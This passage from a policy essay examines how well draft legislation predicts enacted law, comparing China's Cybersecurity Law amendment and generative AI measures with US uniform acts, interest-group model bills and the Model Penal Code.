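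The same amendment shows how a fashionable subject can enter a bill late. Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* (2025) translates the committee's report, which records that some Standing Committee members, local authorities and members of the public wanted the law to respond to AI. The committee added an article under which the state supports AI research, computing power and training data, and improves ethical norms and risk monitoring. The article imposes no specific duty on companies. Late additions on a topical subject may therefore be easier to predict than important ones, because lawmakers can easily agree to a general statement of support.

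### The generative AI measures

The CAC published its draft measures on generative AI on 11 April 2023, less than five months after the release of ChatGPT. Three months later, it and six other government bodies issued the final version, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. Unlike the two laws, the measures became noticeably milder.

| Subject | Draft of April 2023 | Final text of July 2023 |
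| --- | --- | --- |
| Research and internal use | Not clearly excluded | Outside the scope if the public gets no service |
| Training data | Providers must guarantee that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve those qualities |
| Generated content | Must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
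| Security assessment before launch | All services for the public | Services able to shape public opinion or mobilise people |
| Prohibited output | Provider must prevent a repeat within three months | Provider must correct the model, with no fixed deadline |

The first row may overstate the change. In a widely used English translation, the draft covered research and development itself, as well as services to the public. Sun and Zeng (2023), in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, call that reading misleading and argue that the Chinese text applied only to those who offered a service to the public. If they are right, the final text mostly clarified what the draft already meant. But the draft did not define "the public", so a company that used a model only for its own staff could not be sure whether the draft covered it.

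The change to the training-data rule mattered because developers take much of their data from the open internet, and no company could guarantee that all of it was true. Sheehan, in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), called the draft's accuracy requirement a potentially insurmountable hurdle for chatbots. Chinese companies and lawyers raised the same objection, according to Sun and Zeng. Seven Chinese scholars also proposed limiting security assessments to services that could sway public opinion, and the final text did so. Their proposal might have caused that change, or officials might have reached the same view from the companies' complaints.

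In a later paper, Sheehan attributes the outcome to intense debate among scholars and officials, and to technological and economic shifts that changed how the state weighed political control against AI development. The co-signers fit this account, since they include the national economic planning agency and the science ministry, which are partly responsible for promoting the industry. But a rule that nobody could obey would probably have needed rewriting even in a booming economy, so it is hard to separate the economic explanation from the practical one.

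The political controls changed little between the draft and the final regulation. Both versions require output to reflect core socialist values, make providers responsible for content, and require labels on synthetic images and video. Some of the burden that the CAC had removed from the regulation came back through day-to-day practice and a technical standard. Sheehan reports that regulators began to withhold acceptance of a company's filing in the algorithm registry, a government database, until they were satisfied with the model's safety. In October 2023 a standards body drafted a test under which less than 4% of each training dataset could be objectionable.

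### How ideas reach the drafters

Sheehan's "policy funnel" model describes how Chinese AI rules develop before a draft is opened to public comment. It has four layers, starting with real-world events and conditions, such as a new technology or business model. Xi Jinping's priorities and party ideology then determine whether these count as a problem and which answers are acceptable. Scholars, journalists, think tanks and companies argue over solutions in a "world of ideas", and the party and state bureaucracies turn some of these into rules. Proposals can move back and forth between the layers. Sheehan found no sign that Xi had drafted AI rules himself.

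The best-documented example is a duty to protect workers scheduled by algorithms, which the CAC included in its 2021 regulation on recommendation algorithms. The regulation's main purpose was to control online content. Chinese sociologists, including Sun Ping of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, had spent years studying food-delivery riders. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* used their research in a long article about riders who ran red lights to meet delivery times set by software. The article caused a public outcry.

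In July 2021 the State Council called on delivery platforms to improve their algorithms, and seven agencies told them not to use "the strictest algorithm" when setting delivery times. The CAC's draft regulation in August included protections for delivery workers, and the final text of December 2021 kept them in Article 20. Advisers who worked on the regulation told Sheehan that the *Renwu* article was the reason for the provision. Their account is much stronger evidence of influence than a resemblance between two texts.

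Sheehan is less sure of other origins. The idea for the algorithm registry may have come from a law professor, Liu Deliang, who called for one in 2016, or from New York City's directory of the algorithms its agencies use, which an expert mentioned during the CAC's consultations. Tencent popularised the term "deep synthesis" as a gentler name for deepfakes in a May 2020 report, and the CAC adopted the term for its 2022 regulation. Tencent may have regretted this, because its report applied the term to many kinds of AI-generated media and the regulation covered nearly all of them.

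None of these ideas came from a full expert draft. The sociologists wrote research papers, Liu spoke at a forum and gave interviews, and Tencent published a report on commercial uses of AI. Following public scandals and the work of the CAC's known advisers may therefore be more useful for forecasting its regulations than comparing scholars' drafts. Some scholars publicise their advisory roles, so a forecaster can check whether any of them worked on a draft.

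### How far to trust an official draft

The table shows the time from the first published official draft to adoption for three laws and three CAC regulations. The dates for the Cybersecurity Law come from Geopolitechs, and those for the two earlier regulations come from Sheehan.

| Text | Type | First official draft | Adopted | Months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cybersecurity Law | Law | July 2015 | November 2016 | 16 |
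| Data Security Law | Law | July 2020 | June 2021 | 11 |
| PIPL | Law | October 2020 | August 2021 | 10 |
| Recommendation algorithms | CAC regulation | August 2021 | December 2021 | 4 |
| Deep synthesis | CAC regulation | January 2022 | November 2022 | 10 |
| Generative AI | CAC regulation | April 2023 | July 2023 | 3 |

All six texts passed, but the list leaves out drafts that stalled. Some laws also take much longer. Linklaters' *Third time unlucky*, a law-firm note, contrasts the Data Security Law with the Foreign Investment Law, which took over four years. An agency can issue its own regulation when it is ready, but it cannot set the legislature's timetable, so its draft of a law is weaker evidence about timing than a bill that has had its first reading. The CAC released a proposed amendment to the Cybersecurity Law in September 2022, but the Standing Committee adopted an amendment only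 in October 2025, after a new draft and two readings.

The two laws kept nearly everything in their first drafts and added to it, while the CAC withdrew or weakened some of the most demanding requirements in its draft generative AI measures. Not all agency drafts were weakened in this way, however. The CAC had worked on recommendation algorithms since 2019, and its main changes to that regulation after the public draft were additions, including a ban on using algorithms for unfair competition. Sheehan thinks the market regulator probably asked for that ban when it became a co-signer.

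Preparation time may explain the difference better than the type of rule. Officials prepared the PIPL for about two years before its first reading, whereas the CAC wrote the generative AI draft in a few months, while the technology was changing. When officials have prepared a text for years, a forecaster can expect nearly every duty in the first official draft to survive in some form, and can focus mostly on what might be added. When officials have rushed out a draft on a new technology, the requirements that companies say they cannot meet are the most likely to change.

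## Uniform state laws in the United States: how often proposed acts are enacted

The Chinese drafts are too few to yield a base rate. The United States has a much longer series, because the Uniform Law Commission (ULC) has written statutes for the states to consider since 1892 and records which states enact them. It has approved more than 300 uniform and model acts. A few have been enacted by every state, and some by none.

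### How the commission writes an act

The founders of the ULC wanted the states to agree on common rules for state subjects such as commercial paper and divorce, so that Congress would not impose federal ones. Stein (2015), in *Strengthening Federalism*, counts 53 member jurisdictions: the 50 states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and the US Virgin Islands. Each appoints its own commissioners, who must be lawyers and are unpaid. The more than 300 commissioners include judges, legislators, practising lawyers and law professors.

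Gary and Rosenberg (2021), in *Wisconsin's Role in the Uniform Law Commission*, describe how the Commission chooses and drafts acts. Commissioners or outsiders, such as bar associations and industry groups, propose a subject. A committee considers whether uniform rules are desirable and feasible, and may first ask a study committee to test support. The Commission generally avoids subjects that divide the states politically. A drafting committee then works with a "reporter", usually a law professor, who writes most of the text. Its meetings are open, and affected industries send observers. Study and drafting generally take at least three years.

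Commissioners normally debate the text line by line at two annual meetings before each state casts a single vote. Approval requires a majority of the states present and at least 20 votes. An approved act takes effect only in states whose legislatures adopt it (Illinois Legislative Reference Bureau, 2022).

An approved act still has more official support than a Chinese scholars' draft. At least 20 state delegations have voted for it, and commissioners have a duty to seek its introduction in their own states unless they think it unsuitable there. In Wisconsin, four seats on the state's commission go to sitting legislators, two from each chamber, so the commission usually has a potential sponsor among its members.

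The ULC distinguishes uniform acts from model acts. It wants many states to pass a uniform act whole and in nearly identical words. A model act can succeed even if states adopt only parts of it or change the text.

### A very uneven record

The results in the table vary widely. The figures come from Gary and Rosenberg; Stein; Smythe's *Transaction Costs, Neighborhood Effects, and the Diffusion of the Uniform Sales Act*; and Georgeson's *RUUPA a mid year update*, a note by a company that handles unclaimed property.

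| Act | Approved | States that enacted it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negotiable Instruments Law | 1896 | All |
| Sales Act | 1906 | 34 by 1947 |
| Partnership Act | 1914 | All but Louisiana |
| Business Corporation Act | 1928 | 3, and part of it in a fourth |
| Statute of Limitations Act | 1937 | None |
| Commercial Code | 1951 | All, in whole or in part |
| Probate Code | 1969 | Fewer than half, if only complete adoptions count |
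| Marital Property Act | 1983 | Wisconsin only |
| Unclaimed Property Act | 1995 | 19 jurisdictions in 16 years |
| Child Custody Jurisdiction and Enforcement Act | 1997 | All but one |
| Trust Code | 2000 | About two thirds |

Writers tend to mention acts that did unusually well or badly, so the table probably exaggerates the extremes. Kobayashi and Ribstein (1999) reviewed the ULC's record in *Uniformity, Choice of Law and Software Sales* and wrote that states had not, on average, widely adopted the acts that the ULC produced alone, while revisions of the Uniform Commercial Code, which the ULC writes jointly with the American Law Institute, had passed almost as a formality. The Institute, a private body of lawyers, judges and academics, also wrote the Model Penal Code.

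The ULC approved 21 acts at its four annual meetings from 2017 to 2020, or about five a year. Wisconsin enacted 12 uniform or model acts in its last four two-year sessions before 2021, or one and a half a year. If that pace is typical, Wisconsin enacts somewhat under a third of the acts the ULC produces. This rough estimate is based on 12 enactments, some of them probably of older acts, and Wisconsin's commission does not promote acts that it thinks are controversial or expensive. The estimate is fairly close to the 35% of jurisdictions that enacted the 1995 Unclaimed Property Act.

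Recent enactment rates seem to have worried the Uniform Law Commission. In the 2018–19 annual report, the commission's president described asking several internal groups for ways to increase enactments. *Does uniform state law still fit?*, an opinion column in Banking Exchange, offers two reasons for a decline, arguing that banks now pay more attention to federal regulations and that uniform acts take too long to write. It describes one project, planned for two years, that was in its third.

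Enactment is also slow, but early results help to forecast later ones. Eight jurisdictions enacted the 1995 Unclaimed Property Act in its first three years, and only 11 more did so in the next 13. Seven jurisdictions had enacted its successor, approved in 2016, by mid-2019. Bills to enact it in Washington, Minnesota and Vermont were already second attempts. Even without reading the successor's text, a forecaster in 2019 would have had little reason to expect more than about 20 enactments.

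### What predicted adoption

In *An Economic Analysis of Uniform State Laws* (1996), the best-known attempt to explain the pattern, Ribstein and Kobayashi surveyed the ULC's proposals across nearly every area of state law to see which ones legislatures had adopted. They mainly found that states tend to adopt an act where the benefits of uniformity outweigh its drawbacks.

The reasoning is that uniform acts are more useful where people cannot solve the problem of differing state laws themselves. Two large companies signing a ten-year supply contract can agree that New York law applies, so a uniform act would help them little. A shop that sells thousands of small items across state lines cannot negotiate a choice of law with each customer, and neither can two drivers from different states who collide in a third. In cases like these, nobody may know which law applies until a court decides. States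 widely adopted uniform acts for situations where people cannot choose the law by contract, and tended to reject acts for situations where they can.

*The non-uniformity of uniform laws*, a later article by Kobayashi and Ribstein, recalls two other results. States with small legislative resources adopted more of the ULC's proposals, perhaps because they relied on it for drafting. Fewer states adopted model acts than uniform acts, which Kobayashi and Ribstein interpret as a sign that the ULC's lobbying matters.

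The second result is weaker than it looks because the ULC has sometimes changed an act's label from "uniform" to "model" after most states ignored it. The Marital Property Act became a model act after only Wisconsin had passed it, and the 1928 corporation act became one fifteen years after it was approved. If the label sometimes follows failure, low adoption of model acts is weaker evidence about the effect of lobbying.

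The main finding also has a weakness, because it depends on the researcher's debatable judgement of which subjects deserve uniformity. Smythe tested narrower causes on a single act, the Uniform Sales Act. He found that a state's decision depended heavily on whether its neighbours had already adopted the act, and that manufacturers mattered most in the few states that moved early. In a related paper, *Why Was the Uniform Sales Act Adopted in Some States*, he attributes the act's failure to reach every state mainly to the South, where states resisted legal unification and most had poor links to the national transport network. These results fit the economic account reasonably well, since a state that trades more with its neighbours gains more from sharing their law. After the first enactments, a forecaster can also look at which of the remaining states have neighbours that adopted the act.

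Ribstein and Kobayashi argued that the ULC also produces many acts for which the disadvantages of uniformity outweigh its benefits, and that its influence gets some of them passed, so they did not conclude that the ULC was useful. Stein disagrees and credits the success of uniform acts with helping to keep business, commercial and trust law in the hands of the states. Both sides agree that the subject of an act strongly affects its chances of enactment, which matters more for forecasting than their dispute.

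### Two acts from 1999

In 1999 the Uniform Law Commission (ULC) approved two acts on electronic commerce. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act gives electronic records and signatures the same legal validity as paper ones. According to the ULC's *Acts Overview*, it is now law in almost every state. The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA) set rules for software licences and other contracts for digital information. Only Virginia and Maryland enacted it.

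The two drafts had the same author and year and went through much the same process, so none of those things can explain the difference. UCITA made "shrinkwrap" licences broadly enforceable, meaning terms that buyers see only after paying for the software and opening the box. It met organised opposition from consumer groups, librarians, many academics, the Federal Trade Commission and associations of film studios, record companies, newspapers and broadcasters. The Electronic Transactions Act left contract terms mostly to existing law, and few people lose anything when electronic signatures become valid.

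UCITA also lost the support of its most respected backer, the American Law Institute. It had begun as Article 2B, a proposed new part of the Uniform Commercial Code, which needed the Institute's approval. The drafters revised it repeatedly but could not reach a consensus. On 7 April 1999 the Institute and the ULC announced that it would not become part of the Code, and the ULC continued alone. Three Institute members of the old drafting committee declined to advise the new one. Shortly before the final vote in July, consumer representatives and a task force working on the Code's sales rules proposed a ban on certain unfair standard terms, but the ULC did not include it in the act.

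The Institute's withdrawal was mostly a consequence of the opposition, so the two are not separate warnings for a forecaster. The fate of another draft suggests that opposition mattered more than the withdrawal. In 2002 the Institute and the ULC revised Articles 2 and 2A of the Code, on sales and leases. Industry opposed the revision, no state enacted it despite the Code's prestige, and the ULC withdrew it in 2011.

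Federal law encouraged states to enact the Electronic Transactions Act but worked against UCITA. In 2000 Congress passed the E-SIGN Act, which made electronic signatures valid nationally but let a state substitute its own law if it enacted the official text of the Electronic Transactions Act. States that wanted to keep control of the subject therefore had a reason to pass the act with few changes. Critics of UCITA argued that it interfered with federal rules on intellectual property, bankruptcy and consumer protection, and Kobayashi and Ribstein found it unclear whether federal copyright law would override parts of it.

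Kobayashi and Ribstein made their forecast in the year UCITA was approved, so it is a fair test of what an expert could have known. They acknowledged that their 1996 results pointed towards adoption, because quick commercial transactions are the kind that benefit from uniformity. They nevertheless expected the act to do badly, because it had lost its link to the Code and remained controversial. They were right, but they had to give the political facts more weight than their own model. Bills based on earlier drafts had already failed in Virginia and Connecticut, which was another public warning, although Virginia later enacted the final act.

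They also doubted uniform acts on new technology because the ULC moves in large steps separated by years, while software and its contracts change constantly. If an act needs revising, the drafting starts again, and each state must then decide whether to adopt the changes. This is less of a problem for acts on settled subjects such as child custody. The ULC's 2021 act on personal data, where technology and opinion were also changing, met a similar lack of enthusiasm.

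### What "adopted" hides

Counting the states that have enacted a uniform act misses the changes legislatures make before passing it. Elinson and Sitkoff (2022), in *When a Statute Comes With a User Manual*, note that legislatures often enact the text word for word. Others adjust it to local drafting style, and some reject key terms because they disagree with the policy. Every state adopted all or part of the Uniform Commercial Code, the ULC's greatest success, but its original drafters found the extent of the changes troubling. All but one state has passed the child custody act, some with significant modifications.

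Gary and Rosenberg show how Wisconsin edits uniform acts. The state's commission sends each new act to committees of the state bar, whose members know the field and often ask for changes. A legislative office then fits the text to existing statutes. Legislators commonly amend the bill to restore an exception that local law already had and the uniform act lacked. Sometimes the changes are so extensive that the result may no longer count as the uniform act.

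Whether a state has enacted a uniform act is a matter of judgement. ULC staff or members of the drafting committee consider whether the state's law is virtually identical or substantially similar to their text. The Community Associations Institute, a trade association for the managers and residents of shared housing, describes a stricter test, under which a state must adopt nearly the whole act. It was explaining why few legislatures had passed a 116-page uniform act on condominiums and similar property, and guessed that part-time legislators, some with sessions as short as 30 days, found the length overwhelming. Georgeson, by contrast, counts 19 adoptions of the 1995 Unclaimed Property Act, while noting that most of those states adopted large portions of it rather than the whole. A forecaster should therefore decide what will count as an enactment before estimating its probability.

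Counting provisions instead of whole acts gives a different picture. Carney (2014), in *Larry Ribstein's Federalism Scholarship and the Unfinished Agenda*, reports that, on average, 87% of states had adopted each mandatory provision of the Model Business Corporation Act. The American Bar Association wrote that act, and its success led the ULC to withdraw its own corporation act in 1958. Lawyers in each state had copied the Association's text and followed its revisions closely, although nobody had pressed them to adopt it whole.

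The Uniform Probate Code, on the law of wills and estates, shows which parts of an act states borrow when they don't adopt the whole. *The Influence of the Uniform Probate Code in Nonadopting States* compared the Code with the statutes of 23 states that had not enacted it. Two short articles, on estates with property in several states and on joint bank accounts, were each substantially followed in four of them. Article III would have simplified the administration of estates. Only about a third of its roughly 150 sections appeared in any of the 23 states, and no section appeared in more than three. The states borrowed solutions to familiar problems but not the ambitious reforms. China's lawmakers similarly kept the 2019 scholars' principles and dropped their detailed schemes.

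State law can also resemble a uniform act without being based on it. Kobayashi and Ribstein (1995), in *Evolution and Spontaneous Uniformity*, studied limited liability companies, a business form that spread through the states before the ULC had an act on it. Without a central body guiding them, the statutes became significantly more alike where uniformity was useful. Carney puts the adoption rate at 62% for provisions on taxes and on dealings with outsiders, but adds that federal tax rules might have led each state to the same provisions independently.

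Few states enacted the ULC's act on these companies. A prototype from the American Bar Association had already circulated and had more influence, and Wisconsin's lawyers were among those who preferred it. According to Kobayashi and Ribstein, the ULC generally waits until the direction of state legislation is clear, which means that many of its provisions belong in the baseline.

An idea rejected in drafting can be adopted much later. James Barr Ames of Harvard, the first reporter for the Uniform Partnership Act, wanted the law to treat a partnership as an entity separate from its partners. He died in 1910, and the ULC adopted the opposite theory in the 1914 act, so his drafts were a poor guide to partnership law for most of a century. The ULC adopted his view when it revised the act in 1997, and about 40 jurisdictions have enacted the revision.

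### Interest groups' model bills

Companies, trade associations and campaign groups also write model bills, and they have no reason to avoid political controversy. The largest count of these bills comes from a two-year investigation that USA Today and the Arizona Republic published in April 2019 with the Center for Public Integrity, a non-profit newsroom. The two newspapers used software to find similar language between known model bills and nearly a million bills from all 50 states and Congress.

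The investigation found at least 10,000 bills from an eight-year period that lawmakers had copied almost entirely from model legislation, and more than 2,100 of them, about 21%, became law. The method detects only near-verbatim copying, so it misses bills that reword a model's ideas. In a separate analysis, the Center found tens of thousands of bills with identical phrases, but it traced the origin of the language in only dozens of them. Since much legislative language is boilerplate, the shared phrases are weak evidence of copying from interest groups.

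The 21% is also not comparable with the ULC's adoption rates, because the ULC's method is closer to counting states. The 21% is the share of introduced bills that passed, so it leaves out every state where no lawmaker introduced the model. It counts a bill again each time a sponsor reintroduces it, such as a Colorado bill on asbestos lawsuits that failed in both 2017 and 2018.

| Model bill | States where lawmakers introduced it | States where it became law |
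| --- | --- | --- |
| Limits on asbestos lawsuits | At least 32 | 12 |
| Campus speech rules | 13 | 2, and a similar version in a third |
| Sale of recalled used cars | 11 | 2, with 4 still considering it |
| Access to experimental drugs ("Right to Try") | Not given | 41 |

The used-car figures come from the National Press Foundation's *Tracking Copycat Bills*. The asbestos bill became law in 12 states, which is 24% of all states and at most 38% of the 32 or more where it was introduced. Most of these bills were enacted no more often than an ordinary uniform act.

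Right to Try is the exception, and Congress also passed a version of it in 2018. It was meant to give dying patients access to drugs that regulators had not fully approved. Patients had been able to get such drugs since the 1970s through a Food and Drug Administration programme that approved more than 90% of requests. Legislators therefore risked little by voting for the bill, and few had reason to oppose a measure with that name. A model law may be widely adopted only because it changes little.

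Research on who copies these bills is consistent with part of Ribstein and Kobayashi's account. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, a political scientist at Columbia University, found that less experienced lawmakers are more likely to use them. Ready-made text is most useful to legislators with the least time and help to write their own, whether a law professor or a lobbyist wrote it. But he argues that relationships with legislators also matter. The American Legislative Exchange Council, an industry-backed group that writes conservative model bills, approaches legislators when they are first elected and meets them again at events every year. Progressive groups that invested less in such relationships had less success.

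Sponsors are an unreliable source on where a bill came from. The reporters interviewed more than 50 of them, and about half knew they had sponsored model legislation. Another 20 did not know the source or said they had written at least part of the bill. One Pennsylvania legislator had sponsored 72 copied bills, 13 of which became law, and was surprised to hear it. Comparing texts identifies models better than asking sponsors does, though it can miss ideas that spread in other ways. In Wisconsin, a campus speech bill copied almost word for word from the Goldwater Institute, a conservative think tank in Arizona, did not pass, but the state's university system adopted the bill's ideas in new rules.

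## The Model Penal Code: what states kept and what they left out

The Model Penal Code is a complete set of criminal laws that the American Law Institute approved in 1962 for states to use as they liked. No state has adopted all of it. Even so, Robinson and Dubber (2007), in *The American Model Penal Code*, call it by far the most successful attempt to codify American criminal law.

The Institute usually writes "restatements", which set out existing law in an orderly form. It judged American criminal law too chaotic for that and wrote a code instead. Herbert Wechsler, a Columbia law professor, led the drafting. His advisers included judges, lawyers, prison officials, psychiatrists and criminologists. The Institute's members debated the drafts every year until they approved the final text.

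The Institute wrote the code without a government mandate, and the Rockefeller Foundation paid for the work. In *Silent Revolution*, Friedman (2024) argues from the Foundation's archives that the Institute would almost certainly not have attempted the code without this money. The Foundation's officers also pressed the drafters to use more social science.

In a 1981 lecture, published as Wechsler (1983), *Revision and Codification of Penal Law in the United States*, chief drafter Wechsler said that the Institute wanted each state to re-examine its own criminal law with a worked-out proposal in front of it, and that uniformity had never been the aim. A state could therefore use the code as intended and still reject much of it, so measuring adoption rates, as is done for uniform acts, would miss most of the code's influence.

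### Which states rewrote their codes, and when

Robinson and Dubber list 34 states whose new criminal codes took effect between 1962 and 1983. The Model Penal Code influenced all of them to some degree.

| Years | States | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1962–1969 | Illinois, Minnesota, New Mexico, New York, Georgia | 5 |
| 1970–1974 | Kansas, Connecticut, Colorado, Oregon, Delaware, Hawaii, New Hampshire, Pennsylvania, Utah, Montana, Ohio, Texas | 12 |
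| 1975–1979 | Florida, Kentucky, North Dakota, Virginia, Arkansas, Maine, Washington, South Dakota, Indiana, Arizona, Iowa, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey | 14 |
| 1980–1983 | Alabama, Alaska, Wyoming | 3 |

Half of these codes were in force by the end of 1974, twelve years after the Institute finished. No one could have predicted that timing from the model's text. Some states would probably have acted without the model, since Wisconsin's new code took effect in 1956 and Wechsler did not count it as influenced by the Institute's work. He also attributed the wave of new codes to other causes, including substantial federal grants for states that revised their criminal laws.

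Robinson and Dubber name eight more states, including California, Massachusetts and Michigan, where draft codes did not pass. A commission gave Congress a full draft federal code in 1971, and a later version passed the Senate but not the House. Idaho enacted the model itself, effective 1 January 1972, but repealed it effective 1 April after prosecutors objected. If Idaho counts as a failure, at most 34 of the 43 states (79%) that got as far as drafting their own code ended up with a new one. Officials in those states had already decided to work on reform, so the rate is a poor guide to the chances of a professor's draft that no official has taken up.

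States also copied each other. Wechsler, who had sat on the commission that drafted New York's code, said that the Illinois and New York codes, enacted in 1961 and 1965, became models for later states partly because legislators found it safer to follow another state than a text that opponents could dismiss as academic. New Hampshire's drafters, in their *HB 904 Report*, acknowledged the Institute's work alongside drafts and laws from at least eighteen other states. By the 1970s, a forecaster would have done better to compare a state's bill with New York's code than with the Institute's original.

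Judges also used the code. Wechsler counted 1,339 appellate cases that cited it between July 1959 and April 1981, including 86 in Massachusetts, where the legislature had not passed a new criminal code. Comparing only statutes would therefore miss this part of the code's influence.

### The four levels of culpability

The code's most widely copied idea concerns the state of mind that makes someone guilty. Older law used dozens of overlapping terms, such as "malice aforethought". The code replaced them with four:

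- Purpose: the person wants to cause the result, such as a driver who aims at a pedestrian.
- Knowledge: the person is practically certain of the result, such as a driver who escapes through a dense crowd.
- Recklessness: the person knowingly takes a substantial and unjustifiable risk, such as a driver who races down a busy street.
- Negligence: the person fails to notice a risk that any reasonable person would have noticed. The failure has to be a gross one.

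Killing purposely or knowingly is normally murder under the code, killing recklessly is usually manslaughter, and killing negligently is a lesser crime. Each element of an offence can have its own level of culpability. Wechsler gave the example of a law that requires purpose or knowledge for murder but rejects a claim of self-defence if the killer was negligent in believing that he was in danger. If a statute doesn't specify a level, the code requires at least recklessness.

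Wechsler reported in 1981 that half the states had adopted these concepts with only minor changes in wording. Later counts are similar. In *Criminal Law Reform and the Persistence of Strict Liability*, Brown (2012) identifies 24 states that codified the culpability rules. In *Stated Culpability Requirements*, Scott England counts 25 with provisions influenced by them. A forecaster would not have predicted this scheme from existing American law, so the code was informative here in a way that the 2019 Chinese scholars' draft mostly was not.

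The Model Penal Code's scheme of four culpability levels probably succeeded in part because it left the main decisions to legislators, who could attach any level to any crime. It also matched ordinary moral judgement. In studies described in *Principles of Adjudication*, people assigned clearly different liability to reckless and negligent offenders.

The scheme changed statutes more than it changed case outcomes. Brown surveyed decisions in the 24 states he studied and found that courts still often imposed strict liability, meaning guilt without proof of a culpable state of mind on some element of the crime, even though the statutes required them to presume otherwise. England, in *Default Culpability Requirements*, agrees that the rule for statutes that specify no mental state has had little effect so far but denies that courts have ignored it. Wechsler found that only a handful of state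 legislatures had accepted the code's proposal to rule out prison for regulatory offences outside the criminal code unless prosecutors proved at least negligence.

### The felony-murder rule

Under the felony-murder rule, someone who takes part in a serious crime such as robbery is guilty of murder if a person dies during it, even by accident. In many states an accomplice who waited outside is as guilty as the robber who fired. The code replaced the rule with a presumption that a death during one of several listed felonies involved the extreme recklessness that makes a killing murder. The defendant could offer evidence against that presumption.

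Almost every state rejected the Model Penal Code's proposal to replace the felony murder rule with a presumption of recklessness. Ghandnoosh, Stammen and Budaci (2022), in *Felony Murder*, a Sentencing Project report updated in 2026, find that 48 states still have some form of the rule. The other two, Hawaii and Kentucky, went further than the code by dropping the rule without adopting the presumption. Farrell (2025), in *Abolishing Felony Murder*, counts 47 states with the rule because he treats a Michigan court decision as abolition.

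New Hampshire adopted a narrower form of the presumption. The New Hampshire General Court's *Second Degree Murder* (1974) applies it only to a person who causes the death with a deadly weapon during the most serious class of felony. The state also had little existing law to abandon. In *State v. Millette*, a case under the older murder statute, a New Hampshire court explained that neither the legislature nor the courts had ever presumed malice from the commission of a felony.

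The new codes seem to have made little difference even to the general requirement of a guilty mind. Ghandnoosh and colleagues name seven states, New Hampshire included, that have a felony-murder law but require some culpable state of mind about the killing. With Hawaii and Kentucky, there are nine states where taking part in the felony is not enough for a murder conviction. These include six of the 34 states that rewrote their codes (18%) and three of the other 16 (19%). The numbers are small and reflect current law, including changes made by judges, but there is no sign in them that states that used the Model Penal Code were more likely to abandon strict liability for murder.

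A forecaster in 1962 who predicted that each state would keep its existing law on felony murder would have been right nearly everywhere, and existing law would even have marked New Hampshire as a likely exception. Foreign law and scholarly opinion were worse guides, since England had abolished its version of the felony-murder rule in 1957 and nearly all scholars condemned the rule.

Public opinion would probably have led to the wrong prediction. The main surveys date from the 1990s or later, so they can only suggest what people thought in 1962. In 1990–91 Paul Robinson and the psychologist John Darley asked people to judge deaths during armed robberies. According to Farrell, people gave robbers who killed through negligence about 22 to 27 years in prison, and their accomplices about 7 to 9. Respondents punished the killers more than people who were negligent outside a felony, but less than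 intentional murderers.

Farrell surveyed about 500 people in Colorado in 2020 and 500 in Maryland in 2023. More than nine in ten thought their state's rule was excessive, with little difference between Democrats and Republicans. The median sentence they considered fair was four years in Colorado, where the law at the time required life without parole, and seven years in Maryland.

Before these surveys, the legal scholar James Tomkovicz had suggested that the rule survived because the public was more punitive than professors. Farrell's results count against that, at least for people who read a description of a specific case. But very few respondents knew what the law was, and voters rarely press legislators to repeal a rule they have never heard of. Prosecutors know about the rule and benefit from it. Ghandnoosh and colleagues cite two 1970s court decisions holding that its purpose was to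 give prosecutors flexibility in plea bargaining. The prosecutors' success in Idaho was therefore a better clue to why the rule survived than any poll.

Opinion and legislation were also only loosely connected in the two states Farrell studied. Colorado reduced felony murder to second-degree murder in 2021, after legislative committees had heard his results. In Maryland, the sponsor of a 2023 bill to exempt people under 25 from felony murder withdrew it.

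Some states have recently moved closer to the code's position. Binder and Harrington (2025), in *Racially Disparate and Disproportionate Punishment of Felony Murder*, report that California in 2018 and Minnesota in 2023 ended felony-murder liability for people who neither killed nor recklessly risked a death. The code was probably not the direct source, since both states ask whether an accomplice was a "major participant", a test that the Supreme Court used in a 1987 death penalty case. A 1962 forecast that states would come to require recklessness would still be wrong about most states, though it would have been roughly right about New Hampshire by 1974 and about Michigan by 1980, when Michigan's courts began to require at least wanton disregard for life.

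### Sentencing and sexual offences

States widely adopted the structure of the Model Penal Code's sentencing provisions, but not the sentencing policy. Before the code, a state might have a dozen or more different minimum and maximum prison terms, each attached to its own crime. The code assigned every crime to one of five classes, three for felonies and two for lesser offences. Almost all the new state codes did the same, though the number of classes varied.

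One of the code's central ideas was to give judges and parole boards wide discretion, so that the length of a sentence could depend on whether the offender had reformed. Some states accepted parts of this policy, but confidence in rehabilitation then collapsed. Legislatures moved towards fixed sentences, and some abolished parole. Wechsler, the code's chief drafter, admitted in 1981 that ten years earlier, with early results already available, he would have predicted growing acceptance of the policy, and that he would no longer make any prediction.

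By 1981, about twenty jurisdictions had followed the code in decriminalising private consensual sex between adults. But the code also kept the old rule that a husband could not be guilty of raping his wife, which states began to reject in the 1980s. Robinson, in *Can a Model Penal Code Second Save the States for Themselves?*, puts sexual offences at the top of a long list of outdated provisions. The Institute has since revised the code's sexual-offence and sentencing provisions.

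The code's coverage was weakest on drugs. It contained no drug offences and only noted that states might add some. Drug offences are now among the most serious crimes in American codes, and a forecaster who relied only on the draft's provisions would have missed them.

### Do technical provisions survive and political ones fail?

States' responses to the code's culpability levels and felony-murder rule suggest that they accept definitions and structure but reject politically charged rules. Other parts of the code fit that pattern less well. The labels in the middle column are judgements in hindsight, and some are debatable.

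| Provision | Politically charged? | What states did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General principles covering all crimes | No | Most new codes include them |
| Four levels of culpability | No | About half the states adopted them |
| Equal punishment for attempts and most completed crimes | No | Most refused |
| No prison for regulatory offences without negligence | No | A handful accepted |
| Presumption in place of the felony-murder rule | Yes | Only New Hampshire adopted it |
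| Private consensual sex no longer a crime | Yes | About twenty jurisdictions followed by 1981 |
| Wider insanity defence | Yes | More than half adopted it, and many later cut it back |
| Restrictions on the death penalty | Yes | Several states based new statutes on them |

Two of the four technical provisions failed, and three of the four political ones had substantial success. The technical provisions that succeeded left more for legislators to decide than those that failed. General principles and culpability levels gave legislators a vocabulary. Punishing attempts as severely as completed crimes would have decided the outcome for them, and it also conflicted with a widespread intuition that harm makes a crime worse.

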